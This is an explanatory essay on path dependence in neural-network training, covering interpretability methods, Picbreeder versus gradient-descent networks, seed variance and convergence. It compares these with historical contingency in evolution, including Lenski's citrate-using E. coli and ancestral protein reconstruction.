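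They disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist studies the effects of damage to the brain. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they do small general jobs, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and the others didn't. It would therefore be wrong to call any of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, which doesn't help explain what they do. Other methods did better, including one that finds shared patterns of activity and picked out the chip's clock and its read and write signals, but none of the methods came close to explaining how the processor works.

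The test was a somewhat unfair measure of the methods. *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* because of the program in memory, so damaging the processor could never have explained the difference. Better-chosen experiments, such as running one instruction at a time, might have revealed the adder, but a researcher facing an unfamiliar system doesn't know which experiments to choose.

### Disorganised, or orderly in an unfamiliar way

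The 6502 is orderly, yet it looked like a jumble of parts for particular games to anyone who started from the wrong categories. Trained networks may be similar. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The examples that activate it would seem unrelated to the researcher, although a physicist could describe the direction in one word. In a truly disorganised network, the shortest description of a neuron would be a list of the cases in which it fires.

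Testing new predictions can help to tell these explanations apart. If the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape, it should respond to V shapes on things that are neither cats nor cars, and it should stop responding to a cat's face when someone covers the V. If it responds to two unrelated features instead, neither should happen. Researchers should write the description down before testing it, because a clever person can find a link between almost any two things afterwards. The choice of inputs also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that people took up this research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there.

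Any such test also needs a comparison with untrained networks. Bleher mapped how groups of neurons influence each other in small networks trained to sort points into four quadrants. The maps had up to 365 elements, compared with at most 23 for networks Bleher had designed by hand. Untrained networks with random weights gave maps of about the same size as the trained ones, so the size of the maps is not evidence of intricate learned structure.

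Retraining a network can help test whether it groups features arbitrarily or by similarity. Arbitrary combinations should differ in a second network trained from different random weights, whereas groupings based on real similarities should tend to recur. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least interpretable neurons that appeared. They seemed to be growing into neighbouring concepts, which fits grouping by similarity, but picking neurons by eye gives weaker evidence than matching them systematically across many training runs.

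## How the course of training shapes what a network encodes

Retraining a network from new random weights can distinguish real structure from accidents of a single run. But how much two runs should agree depends on path dependence, the degree to which the result of training depends on its order and accidents as well as the task.

If path dependence is high, the features that form first shape the ones that form later. The early features already remove part of the error, so gradient descent is less likely to build alternatives, and a small difference near the start can lead to a different final network. Repeated runs should then produce different networks, but a half-trained network should be a good guide to the finished one. If path dependence is low, repeated runs should produce similar networks, because training replaces early makeshift circuits with better ones. Findings from a half-trained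 network may then not hold for the finished one. But agreement between runs and continuity within a run are separate properties, and nobody has shown that they always trade off in this way.

A case small enough to solve on paper has some of both. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied a network that multiplies its input x by a number a and then by a number b. They trained it to return x unchanged, using examples with random noise in the answers. Any pair with ab = 1 is a perfect solution, including 1 and 1, or 4 and ¼, so the loss does not favour one over another. SGD nevertheless drifts along the curve of perfect solutions until it reaches a = b = 1 or a = b = −1. On that curve, the average squared size of the slopes from a single noisy example is

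4(a² + b²)

which is 64.25 for the pair 4 and ¼ but only 8 for 1 and 1, and SGD tends to settle where the noise pushes the weights around least. The random starting weights determine whether both numbers end up positive or negative, and training erases every other trace of them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives striking evidence that the course of training matters. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by selection, and the other was trained by gradient descent.

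Each Picbreeder picture is drawn by its own small network. The network takes the coordinates x and y of one pixel and its distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²), and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it once per pixel draws the whole picture. The units use various functions, including a sine wave, which repeats, and a bell curve, which has the same value at x and −x. A unit that applies the bell curve to x therefore produces a pattern with matching left and right halves, and any unit whose inputs all come from that pattern has the same symmetry.

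A visitor to the site saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced the next 15 by randomly changing the parents' networks. It could alter weights or add units and connections. The networks started small and grew through these additions. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and they did not need a fixed goal. Someone breeding an egg could switch to teapots if one appeared. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, then a rough face with eyes and a mouth, and later a skull. Kumar and colleagues compare this to animal evolution, in which two-sided symmetry appeared early and later bodies built on it.

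To get the second network, they first rewrote the bred one as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation, because gradient descent had got stuck in all three attempts on the original, irregular wiring. They then replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels of the skull. The resulting image looks identical to the original. Because the two networks share an architecture, gradient descent could in principle have found the bred network's weights, but it found very different ones.

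The inputs are only positions, so researchers can also draw the activations of any single unit as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures become symmetrical early and stay that way. Only 24 of them are distinct, and different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the pictures do not match in any of the 12 layers before the output, and many units show a patchwork of fine detail that looks nothing like a skull.

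Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that mean nothing to a viewer, usually breaking the symmetry. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the bred apple swings the stem, whereas the weights that change the trained apple's size also change its stem. The published figures show selected examples, but the full set is public.

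"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate pieces do the same job, such as drawing each half of a skull, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. A unified, factored representation instead encodes each regularity once and keeps unrelated things apart. A network with either kind of representation could pass every test of its output.

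### Was the network viewed from the wrong angle?

The network trained to draw the skull might be orderly in directions that don't line up with its units, just as a neuron can seem to mix two features until the axes are rotated. To test this, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The pictures became slightly more organised, but were still far less organised than the bred network's. They also changed weights along random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight after a random rotation. The bred network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its structure.

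This reply is good but incomplete. A random rotation is unlikely to be the one that would make a network look tidy, if such a rotation exists, and no rotation would straighten a feature that lies along a curve. Still, the bred network passed the same test without any search for a favourable direction, so the two networks do differ, though "fractured" may be too strong a word.

The cause of the difference is harder to identify. The bred network had human breeders, a different algorithm, room to grow and no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues ruled out one possible cause, the unusual mixture of activation functions, because networks with ordinary ReLU units were just as disorganised. They also cite an older experiment that used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human breeders. Those networks had many more units and connections than the original Picbreeder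 networks, which suggests that having a target matters more than the choice of algorithm.

Human taste may not be essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models that take images as input choose the parents. When the researchers changed the weights of a network bred this way to produce a skull, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly remained a skull. But no unit corresponded neatly to the mouth or eyes, and this was a different skull from the human-bred one, so the two networks can only be compared loosely.

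The shape of the network also matters. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained picture networks by gradient descent and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer, cutting one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The smaller network was noticeably more symmetrical. They scored networks by changing each weight slightly and asking an AI judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard methods of removing weights, applied until the same number were left, produced networks in which no weight passed this test. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and fell quickly with more or fewer. Gradient descent can therefore produce an at least partly orderly network, but only under narrow conditions.

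The networks discussed so far each draw one picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, because the models are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time and may have to learn a separate form of arithmetic for calculus before they have learned the general one. As evidence, they cite GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but its answers can't show whether it used a single procedure for all objects or had learned enough separate ones to cover the cases people try. Training a network on many skulls might also force it to encode symmetry only once, but Kumar and colleagues leave that experiment to others.

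### Rewarding regular activations

Lehman and Stanley, two of the authors of the skull comparison, had suggested with their colleagues that open-ended search might be an important part of the explanation. They have since published a result that weakens this idea. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept ordinary gradient descent, a fixed architecture and a fixed target, and added a second network. The second network is an autoencoder, which tries to reconstruct its input after squeezing it through a layer of very few units, usually two. Its input is the first network's activations. Regular patterns survive the squeeze better than irregular ones, and the first network is trained to minimise

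loss = task error + λ · reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure and starts at zero so that the network can begin to learn the task. The activations are rescaled first, because otherwise the network could reduce the reconstruction error just by shrinking them. The autoencoder also learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, often the top 10%. If it learned from all of them, it would adapt to the irregular ones and the pressure would disappear.

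On the Picbreeder butterfly, this gave units whose pictures were visibly more symmetrical than those from ordinary training. The results varied with the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly worse. One version also had many near-duplicate units, which is part of what "fractured" means, so that network was more regular but not clearly more unified.

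Sheppard and colleagues tested for a measurable benefit using division modulo 97, where x/y is the whole number from 0 to 96 that gives x when multiplied by y, ignoring multiples of 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which is one more than 97. There are 9,312 such problems, and they trained a small transformer on half of them. Networks typically memorise the training half quickly but get almost all the other problems wrong for a long time, then suddenly begin to generalise, which is called grokking. Weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step, makes networks generalise sooner. The table gives the results for the fastest version of the new method.

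| Training | Median steps to 99% on unseen problems | Runs that got there |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and autoencoder | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Autoencoder only | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

That is about 12 times fewer steps with weight decay and 114 times fewer without it. The saving in computing time must be smaller, because each step also runs and trains the autoencoder. Other versions were slower, and without weight decay one generalised in only one of eight runs. Some of the benefit seems to come from any tight bottleneck, since in one version even an autoencoder with fixed random weights cut the steps to about a third. The fastest version compressed the transformer's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each earlier token, rather than the activations of neurons like those in the butterfly pictures.

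The butterfly result is the more direct evidence against the need for open-ended search, since gradient descent produced more regular units without breeders or detours. It doesn't show that the course of training is unimportant, because the extra term changes both the course of training and the final network. The division result shows that pressure towards regularity can make a network generalise much sooner. It doesn't show that the finished networks differ in quality, because the ordinary networks eventually generalised too.

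Sheppard and colleagues have not tried the method on large models, and it would need changes first, because it assumes fixed-length inputs in which each position has a fixed role. They also don't know how fractured large models are. The orderly curves that researchers have found for days of the week and colours are evidence against the suspicion that large models are fractured. As evidence for it, they cite a finding that rewording prompts without changing their meaning lowered GPT-5's score for following instructions by 18.3%. A fractured representation could cause that drop, but so could other things.

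### The same score and different behaviour

Training runs can differ in ways that only the right test reveals. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did this in 100 separate runs, each starting from the same copy of BERT. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer.

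On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs where it is a mistake to assume that one sentence follows from the other because all its words appear there. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

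The training data contain few examples that penalise the shortcut, so models with and without it score about equally well on the usual test. But the models seem to cluster by strategy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found models that used grammar and models that relied on shared words in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A model that has settled in one basin is unlikely to move to the other. All 100 models had started from the same pretrained weights, so a short final stage of training was enough to separate them.

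The random seed matters less for some tasks than for others. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) tested a range of language tasks with five seeds each and reports a variance in accuracy of 12.83 for COPA, a test of reasoning about causes, and 0.07 for QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. QQP's much larger training set probably contributes to its lower variance.

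### Two ways to add on a clock

Two networks can also give the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Addition modulo 12 is easier to follow because it works like a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Both of the main methods the researchers found place the numbers evenly around a circle, which for modulo 12 means 30° apart.

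The first method, which other researchers had already found by reverse engineering, adds the angles. Ten is at 300° and three at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30° after a full turn, and that is the position of 1. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

The second method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify which line, or which slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, and no multiplication. But it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks that use this method compensate by combining several circles,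 each with the numbers in a different order. Zhong and colleagues found that one network got 32.8% of sums right when reduced to a single circle and 91.4% with three.

If a network uses midpoints, the score it gives to the correct answer should fall as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. If it adds angles, the distance should make no difference. In a transformer whose attention was fixed at a constant, the midpoint formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the angle formula for about 75%. A transformer with normal attention, which can multiply, behaved as the angle method predicts.

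When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and the strength of attention, the networks switched sharply from one method to the other, and some ran several imperfect versions of the midpoint method side by side. The starting weights can matter too, but most of the variation comes from the network's design. A researcher who explained one of these networks correctly could still be wrong about another with a slightly different design, even though both would usually contain the circle.

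### Damage that later training does not repair

In the experiments on seeds, the outcome depends on chance. Achille, Rovere and Soatto deliberately changed the order of training in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), using childhood cataracts as an analogy. A child whose cataract goes untreated for too long may never see normally with that eye, even after successful surgery.

Researchers trained networks to recognise objects in 32 × 32 pixel images, which they blurred at first by shrinking them to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained each network on sharp images for another 160 epochs (passes through the training set), so that every network saw the same number of sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one that had seen only sharp images, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors. A 40-epoch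 blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30 and almost none when it began late in training.

Networks first trained on upside-down images or scrambled labels recovered fully. Even starting with pure noise instead of images did less lasting harm than starting with blurred ones. Achille and colleagues propose that this is because a network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist.

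They also measured how strongly the output depends on the weights in each layer. This dependence rose quickly early in training and then fell, even while accuracy continued to improve, and the rise coincided with the period when blur did the most damage. If the blur ended early, the network shifted its reliance from the last layer back to the middle ones, which handle finer detail. If the blur ended after the critical period, this shift didn't happen. The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, so smaller steps late in training can't be the whole cause. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) extends the finding to networks with no nonlinear functions.

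### Evidence that networks converge

Other researchers argue that networks become more alike as they improve. The boldest version of this claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024), is that models are converging on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind different appearances.

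Huh and colleagues mainly measure how far two models' activations agree on which items are similar. They give a thousand captioned pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's activations. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists. It doesn't depend on how the models arrange their units, so it can compare networks of different sizes and designs. Better language models scored higher against vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the models clearly have something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real disagreement.

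Two models could also give every input the same nearest neighbours and still compute with their representations differently, as the networks that do addition by placing numbers on a circle do. So even complete convergence by this measure would not mean that an explanation of one model's circuits applies to another. It would be more encouraging for attempts to translate one model's activations into another's.

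A test from 2025 compares what models predict instead of how they represent it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds each. At many points in training they measured how far apart the models' probabilities for the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

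KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

where p and q are the probabilities that two models give to each possible token s. It is zero if the models agree exactly.

The models converged and diverged in stages during training. For the first 16 or so steps, they all gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. They then converged quickly until about step 256, because they were all learning how common each word is. From there until about step 2,000, they diverged sharply as each began to use context in its own way, although they all kept getting better at prediction. After that they slowly converged again, the larger models faster than the smaller ones. The smallest models ended up about as far apart as they had started.

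Agreement also varied by type of word. By the end of training, models with different seeds largely agreed on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They agreed much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they were further apart than before training. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend with size favours the hypothesis. But larger models also have to handle rarer facts and harder questions, and they may disagree on those instead.

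Two other studies found that runs resemble each other in broad outline. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 language models with new seeds and found that training generally followed a very similar course, apart from a few outlying runs. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compared the layers within each model and found almost the same pattern of similarity between layers across three seeds. Two models could share this pattern and still hold different features, so this result is weaker evidence than it may seem.

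### What recurs from run to run

Separate training runs agree most where the training data allow few good solutions. They reach similar average accuracy on familiar kinds of input, go through the same broad stages, and make similar predictions for common words. Some representations also recur, such as the circular arrangement of numbers in networks trained on modular addition, apparently because the task itself has that structure. When several solutions fit the data equally well, runs differ more in their behaviour on unusual inputs, their predictions for rare words, and often the algorithm that produces the answers. Ordinary test scores mostly measure the properties that runs share, so they make training look less path-dependent than it is.

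The skull networks complicate this division. Gradient descent produced disorganised networks for the skull, the butterfly and the apple, so the disorder is a repeatable result of that kind of training, even if its details are not. Retraining with new seeds would never have revealed the tidier solution, which appeared only in a network with a completely different history.

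## How evolutionary history shapes what organisms encode

Biologists have long argued about how much history matters in evolution. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and replaying it. He doubted that anything like human beings would evolve again, even in a million replays. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, pointed to the many unrelated lineages that have evolved similar adaptations. He argued that evolution can take many routes but reaches a limited number of outcomes, because natural selection leaves organisms only a few good options.

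Gould called the influence of history "contingency" but never defined the term. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, find two ideas in his writing. One is that identical populations may evolve differently by chance, which researchers can test by letting several copies evolve side by side. The other is that an outcome may depend on particular earlier events, which they can test by restarting a population from different points in its past.

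### How one mutation opens the way for another

If every mutation had the same effect on fitness regardless of which others were present, later changes would not depend on earlier ones, as *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) points out. But the effect of a mutation often does depend on the others, which biologists call epistasis. Here is an invented example with two mutations, A and B, where fitness is the rate of reproduction relative to the original type:

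| Mutations present | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 |
| A only | 1.02 |
| B only | 0.97 |
| A and B | 1.10 |

If the effects were independent, the double mutant would have a fitness of about 0.99 (1.02 × 0.97). A population that gets A first can increase its fitness from 1.00 to 1.02 and then to 1.10, and selection favours both steps. If B appears first, its carriers reproduce 3% more slowly than their neighbours and usually die out before one of them acquires A.

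With enough time, most large populations would acquire A, so in this example history mainly affects how long the improvement takes. History can matter more if other mutations are possible. Suppose a third mutation, C, raises fitness to 1.05 by itself but makes A harmful. A population that acquires C first may never reach the combination of A and B.

### Twelve populations and one citrate user

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. The populations live in flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, which allows about 6.6 generations of growth. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample of each population, and the bacteria can resume growing when thawed.

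All twelve populations grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. At least three genes have mutated in every population, though rarely at exactly the same place. Most populations have reached similar fitness in their usual medium but differ considerably on other foods. In the same way, networks trained with different random seeds give similar outputs on familiar inputs but different outputs on unusual ones.

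The medium also contains about twelve molecules of citrate for each molecule of glucose. *E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell, but normally can't import it when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved a way to do so, although each had gone through billions of mutations, enough for every ordinary single-letter change in its DNA to have occurred many times.

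In January 2003 one of the flasks turned unusually cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. By April the flask was cloudy again, and tests showed that the *E. coli* in it was living on citrate. The frozen samples contained weak citrate users starting at generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5% of the population. They rose to 19%, fell to about 1% by generation 33,000, then took over after some became much better at using citrate.

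Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, identified the mutation responsible. The bacteria already had a gene for a citrate transporter, *citT*, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A copying error duplicated 2,933 DNA letters and put one copy of *citT* next to the promoter of another gene, *rnk*. A promoter is DNA that starts the reading of a gene, and this one works when oxygen is present. Further copies of the new arrangement then strengthened the bacteria's ability to use citrate.

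### Restarting evolution from frozen ancestors

The ability to use citrate might have needed only one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time. If so, bacteria from every stage of the population's history should be equally likely to evolve it again. If it depended on earlier mutations, bacteria from later stages should evolve it more often. Blount, Borland and Lenski published a test of this in 2008, and *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) gives the counts. All the experiments started with bacteria that could not use citrate.

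| Experiment | Cultures from before generation 20,000 | New citrate users | Cultures from generation 20,000 onwards | New citrate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 12 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Citrate plates kept for 59 days | 40 | 0 | 300 | 5 |
| More citrate plates, kept for 45 days | 800 | 0 | 2,000 | 8 |

If the starting point made no difference, three or four of the 17 should have come from the earlier bacteria. Blount and colleagues compared the average generation of the successful bacteria with the average expected by chance. The difference was not significant in the largest experiment alone (p = 0.08), but it was in the three experiments combined (p < 0.0001).

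The size of the effect is much less certain. Another 280 cultures from the successful strains produced only two citrate users, a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. Tests of 8.4 × 10¹² ancestral cells produced none, so the ancestral rate is probably below 3.6 × 10⁻¹³. The increase could therefore be twofold or far larger. A higher overall mutation rate does not explain it, because an unrelated mutation occurred at the same rate in both groups.

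Blount and colleagues then tested for epistasis more directly. They put many copies of the *rnk*–*citT* arrangement into the ancestor and strains from three later branches of the population. All four could grow on citrate, but only the strain from the branch that had produced the original citrate users grew quickly and consistently. So the same added DNA worked better with some sets of earlier mutations than with others. The researchers suspected that a mutation in a gene called *arcB* was responsible for the difference, but they could not move it between strains to check.

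### Citrate users within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long wait was due to Lenski's conditions. They gave bacteria citrate as their only food, or added a little glucose or glycerol and transferred the cultures weekly instead of daily. This produced 46 independent citrate users, the earliest after about 12 generations. The generation count overstates the speed, because the bacteria spent most of each week not dividing. Those 12 generations took nearly three weeks, in which Lenski's populations would go through more than 120. This was still far quicker than the 31,000 generations in Lenski's experiment, and Lenski's ancestral strain produced citrate users in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks.

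Like those in Lenski's population, the mutations added copies of *citT* and gave it new promoters. New citrate users typically took four to seven days to start growing on citrate. In Lenski's experiment, the next transfer would discard 99% of them long before that and give the survivors fresh glucose, on which their competitors did better. In *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, a commentary published with the study, Roth and Maisnier-Patin agreed that the idea of historical contingency might need reinterpretation.

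Blount and Lenski replied on Lenski's blog, disputing both the comparison of speeds and the criticism of contingency, according to the biology blog Sandwalk (2016). In their 2018 review with Losos, they accept the new citrate users but note that getting them took prolonged and intense selection for that one trait. This is a reasonable reply, because the daily transfers were the same for all twelve populations and can't explain why later bacteria from one population did better than earlier ones under identical conditions. But Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that the ancestor could reach at least a weak form of the trait without tens of thousands of generations of preparation.

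Later work changed the explanation of what the earlier mutations did. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the ability to use citrate was slightly beneficial in the ancestor, but any citrate users would have lost to bacteria with much more useful mutations for growing on glucose. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later ones made it slightly beneficial again, apparently because some of them helped the bacteria to live on acetate, a waste product of glucose. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015) traces part of this effect to a mutation in the gene *gltA*. By the time citrate use was beneficial again, large improvements on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve. Lenski's side is now somewhat closer to the objectors, since both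 give a large role to whether weak citrate users survive, as well as to how often they arise.

A further disagreement concerns the strain. For each citrate molecule it brings in, the CitT transporter expels a smaller molecule such as succinate, which the cell has to recover to get the full benefit. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) points out that the common laboratory strain K-12 can already recover succinate. Lenski's strain, a descendant of *E. coli* B, needs an extra mutation to do this because it inherited a deletion of five DNA letters that disrupts the system for switching on the succinate transporter. The paper makes this point to correct a model of Lenski's experiment, but it is also a good example of contingency, because an old deletion added a step to later evolution.

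In the news report *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor called the dispute more semantic than scientific. That fairly describes the argument over whether the citrate users count as a new species or contain "new genetic information", but experiments can determine what caused the delay.

Citrate use is also an unusually strong case of history influencing evolution. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments and found that populations under the same conditions usually change in similar directions, especially in overall fitness. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from all twelve of Lenski's populations at generation 2,000 and gave them maltose instead of glucose. The populations differed greatly in fitness on maltose at first but became similar within 1,000 generations. Populations with longer separate histories are less likely to converge.

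### Ancient proteins and changes that are hard to undo

Researchers study much older history by reconstructing ancient proteins, a method explained in *Mechanisms for the Evolution of a Derived Function* (2011). They align a protein's sequences from living species, infer the family tree, and calculate which ancestral sequence makes the living ones most probable. They can then synthesise a gene for that sequence and test the protein it produces. The sequence is only a best estimate, but it lets them study a mutation in roughly the same protein sequence in which it first occurred.

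Joseph Thornton's group has studied the evolution of steroid receptors, proteins that bind to hormones and DNA and control the activity of genes. Hundreds of millions of years ago, one of these receptors evolved to recognise a different DNA sequence. In *Alternative evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein*, Starr, Picton and Thornton (2017) tested variants at four positions in the part that touches the DNA. With 20 possible amino acids at each, there are 160,000 combinations. Hundreds of them performed the new function at least as well as the one that evolved. They all needed earlier mutations that did not themselves improve the new function, though not always the ones that occurred in history.

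The DNA that the protein binds also evolved. *Intermolecular epistasis shaped the function and evolution of an ancient transcription factor* (2015) combined the old and new amino acids in every possible way and measured how strongly each version of the protein bound to 16 versions of the DNA site. Whether a change in the protein helped depended on the DNA, and vice versa, so changes in either could open or close evolutionary paths for the other.

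Epistasis can also make a change hard to reverse. In the invented example, A raised fitness by only 0.02 when it first appeared. Once B is present, losing A lowers fitness by 0.13, from 1.10 to 0.97. Biologists call this entrenchment. Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, found a more severe case in the receptor for the stress hormone cortisol. When they reversed the mutations that had changed which hormones it responded to, the old function did not return and the protein stopped working. Later mutations elsewhere in the protein had become incompatible with the old form. Reversing those later mutations first would make it possible to restore the old function, but doing so does not improve that function by itself, so selection would not favour it.

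### The same body from different genes

Genes can change a great deal while the body they produce stays almost the same, which biologists call developmental system drift. *Understanding developmental system drift* (McColgan and DiFrisco, 2024) reports that it may be widespread. For example, the worms *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus*, whose lineages separated about 250 million years ago, both form a vulva, the opening through which they lay eggs. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* reports that *C. elegans* forms it using a chain of chemical signals called EGF/RAS, while *P. pacificus* uses a different chain, WNT.

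Small changes that compensate for each other can cause this kind of drift. Suppose an embryo needs about 20 units of a protein, and makes them when a signal of strength 10 acts on a gene with sensitivity 2. If a mutation weakens the signal to 9, the embryo makes 18 units, which may do little harm. Another mutation that increases the sensitivity to 2.2 then raises the total to 19.8. After many such steps, the signal might be 5 and the sensitivity 4, and the embryo would still make 20 units.

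Something similar seems to have happened in the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*. In fly embryos, substances the mother puts in the egg act on a network of "gap genes" that helps divide the body into segments. *Quantitative system drift compensates for altered maternal inputs* (2015) found that the mother's contribution has changed in this fly, and that changes in how strongly the gap genes affect each other compensate for it.

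Nobody can observe 250 million years of evolution, but a simulation can test whether gene regulation can keep changing while selection favors the same result. *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development* (2026) simulated networks of genes that control a meristem, the growing tissue of a plant. The populations matched the target pattern by generation 30,000. The researchers then made five copies of each of the eight best populations and let them evolve separately for another 50,000 generations. After excluding the copies of two populations whose fitness was still rising, they found that the way the genes regulated each other kept changing with almost no change in fitness. The networks were much simpler than those in real plants, so the result shows that such drift can happen easily, but not how fast it happens in nature.

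### What a part of a genome is for

It is therefore risky to assume that every part of a genome is there because the organism now needs it. The citrate users, whose history is known, carry extra copies of *rna*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down RNA. The gene was copied because it happened to lie in the same duplicated stretch as *citT*, and it has no role in the explanation of citrate use.

An organism may depend on a part because of its evolutionary history, even if other parts could do the same job. Blount and colleagues found 13 descendants of a citrate user that had lost the ability, and all 13 had also lost the duplication, which is good evidence that these bacteria depended on it. But 19 citrate users from the replays had several kinds of mutation and several different promoters driving *citT*. Citrate use needs some way of switching on the transporter, and the *rnk* promoter is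 only one of them. Deleting a part can show that this organism needs it, but we have to compare other ways of doing the same job to learn whether the function requires it.

Living species share much of their history, which limits what comparing them can show. A stretch of protein may be the same in all of them because later changes in a common ancestor made it hard to change, even if other sequences would work. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (2021) tested how much the starting point matters by evolving new binding abilities in ancient and modern proteins. The starting protein strongly affected which sequences evolved, so the paper recommends that engineers begin with several distantly related proteins. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a 2026 review, describes building sequences that evolution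 could have produced but didn't, so that biologists don't have to rely only on those that survived. Biologists have also put human genes into yeast and stripped a bacterial genome down to the parts the cell needs to live.

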